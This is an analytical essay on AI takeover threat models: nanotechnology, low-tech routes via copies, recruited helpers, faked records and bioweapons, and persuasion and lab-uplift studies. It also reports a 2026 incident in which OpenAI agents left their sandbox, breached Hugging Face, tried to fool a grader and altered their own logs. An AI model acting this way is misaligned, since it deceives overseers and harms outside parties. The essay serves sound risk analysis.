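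Reliability is still a long way from what a factory would need. Cowie and colleagues report success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 percent for the four steps that make two adjacent four-atom chains, which together give about a 70 percent chance of completing the eight-atom object. At 95 percent per step, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, and the Nanofactory Collaboration expected a medical nanorobot to contain many billions of atoms. Some errors can be corrected, as when Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom and carried on. But each tool molecule delivers only one carbon pair before the chip has to move to a fresh one, and all of the carbon placement was done in an ultra-high vacuum at 4 kelvin, about minus 269 degrees Celsius.

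The evidence also comes from preprints by one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the underlying data as its intellectual property. I think the results are probably right, because the papers give counts of failures as well as successes, but outsiders cannot easily check them. titotal had guessed that a rerun of the old project might make progress by trying silicon, which is what happened.

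### Outside the vacuum chamber

The Ottawa experiments all take place under conditions that a free-living replicator would not have. In *grey goo is unlikely* (2023), bhauth, a blogger who writes about chemistry, argues that the takeover scenario fails because of this difference. The post criticizes the idea of a self-replicating microscopic machine that works differently from all living things and is better as a result.

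Most of the objections are that the conditions for building diamond conflict with those for replication. Adding carbon to diamond at ordinary temperatures takes very reactive ingredients, which would destroy any enzyme and react with air or water, so the work has to happen in a high vacuum. A replicator also has to bring in raw materials and move them between compartments, and gas would leak in with every delivery. bhauth thinks that pumping it out again would take too much energy, if a pump that small is possible at all. Without a liquid inside, the moving parts would clump together, because the forces that make surfaces stick are very strong compared with other forces at that scale.

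Another objection is that a machine with rigid arms would still need enzymes. Molecules shake violently at room temperature. Enzymes cope because they are flexible, and they have to change shape anyway to grip and release molecules. A stiff arm can place things precisely only if it holds a stiff tool, but bhauth says that this combination could not do the chemistry that turns sunlight or fuel into usable energy and parts. The machine would therefore need enzymes, and ribosomes to make them, which would make it a living cell with added arms that only build more arms.

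bhauth makes about fifteen points at speed, and commenters complained that non-experts could not check them all. One asked what was wrong with the simulated tool tips, which do not resemble enzymes. Another said that bhauth considers each problem alone, with one assumed solution, when a designer could change several things at once. Electricity or mechanical force can cross the wall of a vacuum chamber, for instance, and fuel molecules need not. The same commenter suggested using biology for bulk growth and dry machinery for the products that biology cannot make. bhauth's reply to the possibility that a superintelligence might find something else is the weakest part of the post. It is that if a mind slightly better than John von Neumann's could invent such machines, "even I would at least be able to see how it would be done".

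Still, the objections about vacuum and clumping are serious, and the 2026 experiments do not address them. bhauth limits the conclusion to grey goo and says a superintelligent AI might have other plausible ways of taking over.

### What algae prove

The reply in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on the example of algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins can build other things, such as bone and wood. Self-replicating machines of this size are therefore physically possible.

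To argue that something more powerful than algae could be built, Yudkowsky and Soares need to explain why evolution left so much room for improvement. One reason they give is that evolution is slow. By their figures, a mutation that improves reproduction by 3 percent has only a 6 percent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes 768 generations on average when it does. Evolution also can't reach some designs, because every small change has to be useful immediately. They think genes could almost certainly code for a tiny arm that moves single atoms, but half an arm would help no organism. Evolved materials are also weak. The forces that hold a protein in its folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. They suggest that evolution settled on weakly held proteins because small random changes to them often produce something useful.

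This is a good explanation of why life is not made of diamond. But weak bonds are also useful because they break easily. Enzymes can release their products because they hold them loosely, and titotal expects that any solution to the sticky tool problem would also rely on weak forces. If so, some of what looks like poor engineering by evolution solves the problem that made Mann and colleagues' tool fail four times out of five.

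The comparison with human technology has a similar gap. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can, and engineers do often beat biology on one measure. But aircraft can't reproduce from materials around them, and building them takes mines, refineries and millions of workers. The replicator in the takeover scenario has to outperform living things and also reproduce as they do, and algae show only that the reproduction is possible.

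How fast replicators would spread is also uncertain. Many algae double in ten to twenty hours, and one recently developed strain takes just over two, while Drexler's calculations allow for one hour. Freitas calculated that replicators living on sunlight and air could black out the sky in under three days, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that he relied on a mistaken assumption and that the real figure might be three hours or thirty days. All of these figures concern the speed of spread once the first replicator works, not how long it would take to develop.

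Algae also do not show that anyone could control such machines. Each cell follows its genetic instructions, but populations of cells mutate, run short of nutrients such as iron, and are eaten by other organisms. Algae have lived on sunlight for more than a billion years without overrunning everything else. To spread worldwide and then act on command, a replicator would have to escape these limits while keeping its instructions intact.

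### How much could thinking replace experiments?

Past work on mechanosynthesis gives some reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's guess that a superintelligence would need only a short period of experiments. Blue and colleagues write that it was hard to predict whether the tool would drop its carbon or keep it, because the calculated bond strengths differed so little and their model had limits, and they found out by trying it 197 times.

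A superintelligence would calculate better than human researchers, but it would face the same equations. Exact quantum calculations become infeasible beyond a handful of atoms, so everybody uses approximations and checks them against measurements. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had already measured more than a hundred thousand of them. Nobody has a comparable collection of measured mechanosynthesis steps. There is therefore much more data for the protein stages of Yudkowsky's chain than for the later ones, where the machines are no longer made of protein. Some of the lost time was avoidable, though, since a cleverer planner might have seen in 2008 that silicon was the place to start.

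Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under titotal's post that he thought it missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. He put the probability that a self-copying nanofactory made of diamondoid is possible in principle at about 80 percent, or 95 percent if it could use any material. He guessed that there was a roughly even chance that some very powerful nanofactory would appear, but only a 5 percent chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal gave the diamondoid version a 0 to 10 percent chance of being possible even in principle. With all materials allowed, titotal was over 95 percent confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible, but had no idea how much more impressive. Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his number and suspected that titotal had done the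 same.

Kokotajlo and titotal agreed that diamondoid was an unlikely choice and that replicators better than bacteria were probably possible, but they disagreed about laboratories. titotal thought that an AI working in secret would be stuck, because human lab staff work at human speed and an automated laboratory would take humans years to build. Kokotajlo replied that he was not assuming secrecy. With "an obedient human nation of servants", the AIs could direct people's manual work and might have an automated laboratory in a year or two.

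That is a fair answer about speed, but it changes the purpose of the nanotechnology. In the original scenario, the AI needs molecular machines because it has no other way to act physically. An AI that commands a nation has mostly taken over by other means. titotal replied that somebody in the obedient nation would surely tip off the rest of the world, unless the AIs had some sort of mind control, "in which case why the hell would they need nanotech?"

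## Which routes to takeover need no nanotechnology, and what evidence supports them?

Several people who worry about takeover would answer titotal's question by saying that the AI wouldn't need nanotechnology, because computers, factories and human helpers would be enough. If they are right, it matters much less whether anybody can place carbon on diamond.

In the older story, though, the nanobots did several jobs, and a low-tech route has to do each of them another way. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, lists what an AI would lose without them. Nanobots would be ready within weeks and might also give the AI much better computers. An AI that builds ordinary robots is visible, so people may attack it before it finishes. If it kills people slowly, the survivors have time to fight back. If it still runs on the electricity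 grid, people can stop it by cutting the power.

### Three hundred million remote workers

The best-known argument for AI takeover without nanotechnology is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. The AIs in his argument are no smarter than people and have no bodies, but each can do whatever a person could do working remotely from a computer. He assumes that they coordinate to overthrow humanity and leaves their motives for later posts.

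His argument is mostly about numbers. Developing an AI system takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so whoever has just trained a human-level AI already has the machines to run a great many copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need:

1. Training the system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations.
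2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years.
4. The same amount of computing could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each.

The number of AI copies would equal around 6 percent of the world's working-age population, or more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so Karnofsky expects their number to reach billions.

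The result depends heavily on the inputs. Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and substituting that estimate alone reduces the population to 30 million. He notes that using all of the report's central values would raise the total, because training would then cost much more. Since 2022, AI companies have also improved their models by letting them compute for longer on each question, which reduces the number of copies the same machines can run. Still, 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would be a formidable opponent, so the argument holds even if the estimate is quite far off.

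The more serious difficulty is that people can switch off servers. Karnofsky answers that the AIs could establish an "AI headquarters", a property where they can operate safely. They might recruit people to rent servers for them, through bribes, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. They might stay on their owner's machines and fake the records to look as if they are working for the company. If they already operate military equipment, they might defend some territory or strike a deal with a government. From a headquarters they could make money, build robots and develop weapons, including biological ones, until countries hesitated to attack them, as they now do with some small but well-armed states.

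Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent a takeover. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computers and few AIs using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could earn money, rent servers through human allies and copy itself, and from outside it might look like a finance firm.

Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. This is a good answer to people who say that something without a body can't be dangerous. But the people on the other planet would have their computers with them, whereas the AIs' computers are in our buildings and use our electricity. Karnofsky includes a headquarters for the AIs in his argument to remove that difference, but he says himself that he can offer only examples of how that part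 might go.

His reply to the idea that rival AIs would keep each other in check also relies on an assumption he made from the start, that AIs from competing companies and governments would side with each other. He says the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs against that of humanity, which is true if the AIs are on the same side.

### Starting with one country, or one company

The forum post about robotic infrastructure describes a world in which neither nanotechnology nor vastly superhuman intelligence is possible. An AI first gains control of a single country, perhaps as a politician's secret adviser. Robots there build more robots until the AI no longer needs people. The author guesses this would take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The AI then uses biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones against everybody else.

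The post acknowledges many of the weaknesses in its scenario. An AI that could take one country might not be able to take the others in the same way, because governments differ. It would also be hard to time the takeovers together, and other AIs could take other countries in the meantime. The robots would probably have to go underground to stay hidden, so they could not use sunlight. The post estimates that the robot economy would eventually be comparable in size to the whole world economy, and concedes that hiding it could be difficult. That is surely an understatement, and a year seems far too short to build it. China's industrialisation took decades, even with the help of foreign trade and no need for secrecy.

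In another version of the low-tech argument, the company that built the AI follows its advice on how to train the next model because the advice is good, and rivals that refuse such help fall behind. The AI gains influence over the rivals' systems too. It designs robots that firms and armies want to buy, and after some years most of the economy runs on them, while the AI's overseers see only what it shows them. In this version, automating the economy is harder than killing people, but humans would do most of the automating themselves because it is profitable.

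People who tell this story often compare it with Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed normal readings. They also mention the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The invaders had steel, gunpowder and some resistance to the diseases they brought, and they exploited local discontent. These ordinary advantages were enough to destroy the Aztec state.

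Three longer stories from 2025 combine these elements. In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, hundreds of thousands of copies of a misaligned AI do research at a leading company. In the worse of its two endings, the United States and China let AI systems build robot factories to keep up with each other, and the AI kills nearly everyone once robots can replace human workers. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* describes a faster takeover through a war and engineered diseases, after which the AI relies on people it has kept alive to rebuild industry. In Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story, the AI escapes, earns money, recruits helpers and releases a virus that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatment.

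| Scenario | What it relies on in place of nanotechnology | Who does the physical work | What has to go unnoticed | Advanced biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Hundreds of millions of human-level copies | Recruited people, then robots | The headquarters, until it is too strong to attack | One option among several |
| Robotic-infrastructure post | Control of one country | Its citizens, then robots | About a year of building | Yes |
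| *AI 2027*, worse ending | Hundreds of thousands of fast copies and the trust of governments | Workers in robot factories, then robots | The AI's real goals, for years | Yes |
| Clymer | Copies outside the company's control, and a war | Surviving people, then robots | The escape and the preparations | Yes |
| Sable | Escaped copies, money and an epidemic | Recruited people, then robots | The escape and the cause of the epidemic | Yes |

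Four of the five scenarios rely on advanced biology, and Karnofsky keeps it as an option. These low-tech scenarios are closer to the nanotechnology one than their label suggests, because a virus is also microscopic, copies itself and spreads without help. Viruses, unlike diamondoid replicators, already exist. But a virus can only kill people. It can't repair a power station or make a computer chip, so each of these scenarios also needs robots, obedient people or both.

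### Who would run the power stations?

The main objection to low-tech takeover is that AIs depend on human industry even more than people do. A person can survive for a while on stored food and well water. An AI needs working chips, electricity, cooling and spare parts, which come from supply chains involving millions of people. Without its operators, the electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks. An AI that wiped out humanity before automating mines, power stations, chip factories and the transport between them would soon destroy itself too. Automating all of that would take years and would be hard to miss.

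Some people reply with an extreme case in which everyone on Earth dies, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last about thirty years. Chips can last for decades if kept cool and clean, and the remaining houses and data centres would be full of them. The robots could build more robots from scrap and salvage chips to run more copies of the AI. Student-built robots that cost about $20,000 can already cook a meal while a person controls them. A new chip industry could also be far simpler than ours, because it would not need to be cheap.

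Objectors can accept much of this and still say that the recovery would be slow. The story depends on an AI that fits on one chip. A modern data-centre chip is fast enough by Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations per second, but today's largest models need several such chips just to hold them in memory. Each chip draws around 700 watts, and a household solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over days, nights and seasons, so each chip would need about ten panels and a bank of batteries. A good engineer with hands might manage this, but nobody has yet shown a group of robots that keeps itself running on salvaged parts, let alone one that expands.

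A simpler reply is that the AI need not kill anybody until it is ready. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that humanity will probably not regain control once it has lost it, so the AI "would have billions of years" to carry out its plans. In the meantime, people would keep the power stations running because they would still be living in the same economy, though the AI would control it.

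This is a good reply as far as takeover is concerned, since a takeover does not require anyone to die. But an AI that governs through existing institutions would take over gradually, much as Stalin spent years making and breaking alliances inside a party that already ran a country. People would have many chances to notice and interfere.

According to the forum post on robotic infrastructure, an AI could kill everybody and itself, or rule over living people, without robots. It would need an industry that runs without humans only if it were to continue after they were gone. The dependence on human industry is therefore a strong objection to sudden extinction followed by a machine civilisation, but a weak one to takeover in general.

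### The swarm at OpenAI

All of the scenarios begin with AIs getting out of the place where people put them, cooperating with other copies, and keeping at it for some time before anybody stops them. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI did all of these things to some degree, and no human had told them to. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, taking actions on a computer.)

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and return a piece of hidden text, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with weaker safeguards than the company's public products so that researchers could see what they were capable of. Some tasks may have had no solution. Before the incident,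 OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

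The agents also organised themselves. One took on the role of coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agent runs, the investigators found nine that had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments because the results would be useful to the others.

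None of this was an attempt to gain power. The agents had worked out early on how to obtain the flags without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the grading program would also check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about the grader so that they could fool it. Because the grader made no such check, the effort did not improve their scores, according to OpenAI.

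How long the agents acted before anyone stopped them matters for the takeover scenarios. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents reached the open internet on 26 May and had administrator rights on the internal service a month later. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet use in late May, but the people who handled a service outage in early July did not know what the messages meant. They accidentally cleared the message board while repairing the service, and the agents built another within days. After attacking Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's network. By the time an alert led the company to investigate on 19 July, the agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion three days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

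The response came 68 days after the first recorded note. This was not one plot that stayed hidden throughout, since several models in separate training and test runs were involved and the signs were visible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. Anyone relying on human vigilance was hardly better off than if the models had concealed everything.

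The incident also gives some support to Karnofsky's idea of faked records. The agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions, and in about 7 percent of the logs that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The cases they saw were small tests aimed at the automated grader, though a human reviewer would have read the same logs.

The investigation's evidence is limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at a single week, and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI is an interested party, but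 much of its own account admits things a company would rather not admit.

I think this evidence establishes that current AI agents can break out of a poorly guarded environment, cooperate by the hundred and get into another company's systems. It does not show that they could survive a determined attempt to stop them. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on the day it investigated. None of the 16 entries in its timeline records agents copying their own model files to outside computers, earning money or recruiting a human, which are all early steps in Karnofsky's route to a headquarters. The agents used OpenAI's computers throughout, and his calculation assumes about 250,000 times as many agents.

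The agents were also poorly coordinated. They blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it recognised that attacking a real company was outside its task. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. It is worrying that the agent with better judgement was the one under pressure, but a takeover would need much better coordination than this.

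The incident best fits the company version of the takeover story. Agents that wanted to stay could have used the same access to protect a hidden foothold, bring later models into it and weaken the monitoring, while the company handed over more and more of its work. These agents had no such aim and made little effort to hide from humans, but the incident doesn't show whether future agents would have that aim. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including freely available ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

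### Can an AI talk people into helping?

The low-tech scenarios all need human help at some stage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

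In the first three, participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their mind, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted about a neutral topic. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000. One group of persuaders was selected through a tournament that began with 1,154 people. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for time to prepare.

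| Human persuaders | Change in attitude they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap a little. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, once the researchers allowed for chance.

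The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with the unrestricted AI contained about 37 factual claims, compared with 12 for the slowed one, and the number of claims closely tracked how persuasive the AI was. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

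The fourth experiment tested whether an AI could get people to act, as well as change their opinions. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

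The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers measurably affected a new decision to give.

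The averages may understate how much the results support the low-tech argument, because an AI that wants a few people to rent servers or open bank accounts doesn't need to persuade the typical person. It can talk to millions at once and work with the ones who agree. AI's advantage in the experiments was producing a lot of text quickly. Both points fit Karnofsky's emphasis on numbers fairly well.

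But the participants in the experiments had signed up for a paid study, and the AI asked them for less than a pound at most and for nothing risky, illegal or disloyal. Persuading a general to hand over a weapons system, or a chief executive to ignore the security team, is a different task, and the target's colleagues might object. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that messaging platforms check identities, and that unpaid people may not sit through fourteen minutes of argument. This work gives some support to scenarios in which an AI uses persuasion to recruit a handful of helpers, but very little to scenarios in which it uses persuasion to control a government.

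### Helpers in the laboratory

Four of the five scenarios need a biological weapon, so they depend on whether an AI could get one made. People would have to do the laboratory work, as in the first stages of Yudkowsky's chain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps beginners with laboratory work.

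Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory during the summer of 2025. The tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the researchers used a harmless virus and left out several steps that a real project would need. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' filters against dangerous questions switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

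Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing human cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent) and tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may also have made success less likely.

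Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that AI was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Fewer participants finished than the researchers had expected, which was about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group. With so few successes, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is therefore stronger evidence against a huge improvement than against a moderate one. The study also tested models from mid-2025, which later models have far surpassed, and no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do.

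An AI with money could hire trained biologists who don't know what the work is for, so the trial's failure to make experts out of students in two months may not be a great obstacle. But the participants got a stocked laboratory and safety training, while an AI's helpers would have to set up their own laboratory and test the results without drawing attention. Biologists also doubt that anyone can design a pathogen to order. Small changes have effects that nobody can predict without trying them, and the more lethal a disease is, the faster people stop travelling and meeting. The trial shows that laboratory skill was still a bottleneck in 2025, as it was for Moriarty's team with their diamond, but it gives little evidence of what an AI far better than any biologist could do with a competent staff.

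### How hard is it to kill everyone?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 report from RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate changes to the climate, leaving aside its motives. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the findings to a general audience in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

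RAND researchers found it surprisingly difficult to describe how AI could cause human extinction. They judged a single nuclear winter unlikely to do so. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places the disease might never reach, and robots would need much more development before they could find them. RAND did not rule out extinction, particularly over a long period, but the AI would need to intend it, gain control of physical systems, persuade or trick people into cooperating, and keep running without human maintenance.

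Existential Risk Observatory answers that an AI in control would have easier options, such as ordering one part of the population to kill another. Governments have carried out genocides with very simple technology. The point is true, but it assumes the AI already has control, and RAND's calculation was partly meant for AIs that don't have it yet. The two sides have different orders of events in mind. An AI that kills people before taking control faces all of RAND's difficulties and also needs someone to run the power stations. Killing would be much easier for an AI that already had control, but it would no longer be necessary for the takeover.

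Of RAND's four conditions, the ability to run without human maintenance has the least evidence. The July incident took place entirely on computers that people powered and repaired, and no evaluation from 2025 or 2026 described here comes close to testing a robot industry that could replace those people.

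## Can anyone predict that an AI would win without predicting how?

Every route to takeover described so far includes a step that someone can reasonably doubt. The tool might not release its carbon, for example, or there might be nobody left to run the power station. Many people who expect an AI to win are not much troubled by this, because they think you can know who will win a contest without knowing how, and that this would be true of a contest with a superintelligence.

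### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Yudkowsky worked out the reasoning in two blog posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he compares Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, with an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess either player's next move, he could only pick the one that looked best to him, so he would make the same guess for both. He says his belief that Kasparov is better is instead a belief about how the game will end. He expects the final position to be one of the vast number in which Kasparov has won. This prediction is vague, but a loss or a draw would count against it.

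In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, yet he is sure they will arrive. This is odd, because people usually make predictions by working forward from the present, as astronomers do with the planets. Yudkowsky instead has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get there, and knows the city.

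Commenters gave more ordinary examples. If you set a thermostat to 20 degrees, you know next week's room temperature but not when the heating will come on. A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost, pointed out that you can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss, though the coin is presumably not intelligent. Predictable results with unpredictable steps are common, and they aren't by themselves a sign of intelligence.

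In the other post, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky says that when a stronger player makes a move he didn't expect, he becomes more confident that he will lose. A commenter replied that an opponent who moves at random is just as surprising, and that the sillier the moves, the more confident you become of winning. Yudkowsky himself describes a similar case, a machine that picks each move with the probability he would give to Kasparov choosing it. He would find this machine as hard to predict as Kasparov, but it would play much worse because it would occasionally pick a terrible move to which he had given a small chance.

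Saying that a superintelligence would do things we can't imagine isn't enough to support the argument that it would win. A surprising move is a reason to expect to lose only if you already have good reason to think your opponent is stronger.

MIRI's current version, *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, tries to supply that reason. It starts with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and quotes Stuart Russell's remark that the world is "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than we do. It then proposes that a superintelligence would be at least like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. Bensinger expects such a nation to beat us for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one.

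He admits that thinking ten thousand times faster does not mean inventing things ten thousand times faster, just as a car a hundred times faster would not get the shopping done in a hundredth of the time. But he argues that a fast thinker would treat every experiment the way engineers treat a space probe, planning carefully and running quick simulations so that it needs few slow tests. He also expects it to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, because small things work faster.

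This version therefore still relies partly on a mechanism. Bensinger doesn't specify the device, but he expects new technology, probably something small, to decide the outcome, so doubts about how far thinking can replace laboratory work still apply. The comparison of armies also depends on knowing what the later army carries. An 11th-century commander could predict his defeat without picturing a tank, but only if somebody had convinced him that the strangers were a thousand years ahead and had brought the fuel they needed.

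*We'd Lose*, a chapter in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, discusses similar worries, including how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anybody and whether a decisive technological lead would take a long time to build.

### The arithmetic of chess ratings

Chess players can put numbers on Yudkowsky's point about Kasparov. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

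1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A lead of 400 points gives a ratio of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An average score of 0.91 per game over a hundred games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. The best chess programs have ratings several hundred points above those of the best humans. The ratings are only roughly comparable because the two groups seldom play each other, but the program would be the overwhelming favorite in a match.

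The formula contains nothing about openings, sacrifices or endgames, so you could use it to forecast a match without knowing how the pieces move. In that sense, Yudkowsky is right, and people make such predictions every day.

But someone has to supply a value for *d*. A rating summarises past results, so a player who has never played a rated game doesn't have one. It also measures strength at chess, where both sides follow the same rules and start with the same pieces. A forecast about humanity and an AI would need substitutes for the past results, the shared rules and the equal starting positions.

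### No record to go on

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* said we can predict Kasparov's win because his record shows he can beat ordinary masters. There is no such record for humanity against a superintelligence, because they have never competed and there is no chain of common opponents from which to work out a rating.

A record can mislead, though, when one side is improving quickly. *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, describes how this happened in chess. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet $1,000 that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 with a 4.5–1.5 match victory, but he lost one game, the first a computer had ever won against a master. In 1988 two machines beat grandmasters. Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996, then lost the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Anyone who predicted the rematch from the 1996 result would have picked the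 wrong winner, but might have done better by considering the machines' thirty years of improvement.

This supports the people who expect an AI to win, since it would be foolish to take comfort from no AI ever having beaten humanity. But the chess forecaster could extrapolate from thirty years of results in the same game. For takeover, there are results only for parts of the task, such as the persuasion experiments and the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody knows how to combine them into one rating. A separate problem is whether anything short of a real takeover attempt could test the claim.

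### Rules that either side can break

A beginner playing a chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure that it won't knock over the board. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an explainer on Arbital, a site for AI safety ideas, uses this example to distinguish an AI that people can't predict inside a game from one that they can't predict in the world at large.

Bensinger thinks the lack of fixed rules makes our position worse than in chess. Real life offers so many options that we could foresee a hundred kinds of attack from a superintelligence and still miss most of the possibilities. Speed also matters more in real life, because chess players take turns. A chess opponent who thinks ten thousand times faster still gets one move for each of yours, but in real life the faster side can act again while the slower one is still deciding what to do.

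The lack of rules also helps the human side. People can cut the power, refuse to obey, change the law or decide not to connect the machine. They also decide the starting conditions, whereas a chess player can't choose the opponent's pieces.

Luck also makes the winner harder to predict. Chess involves no dice or hidden information, but in poker a much better player still loses many hands. If a conflict between an AI and humanity depended heavily on chance and hidden information, the same difference in skill would make the result less certain than in chess. Nobody knows how much luck would matter. A cleverer side might find ways to rely on it less, and the AI would presumably wait for good odds before acting.

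### Playing without a queen

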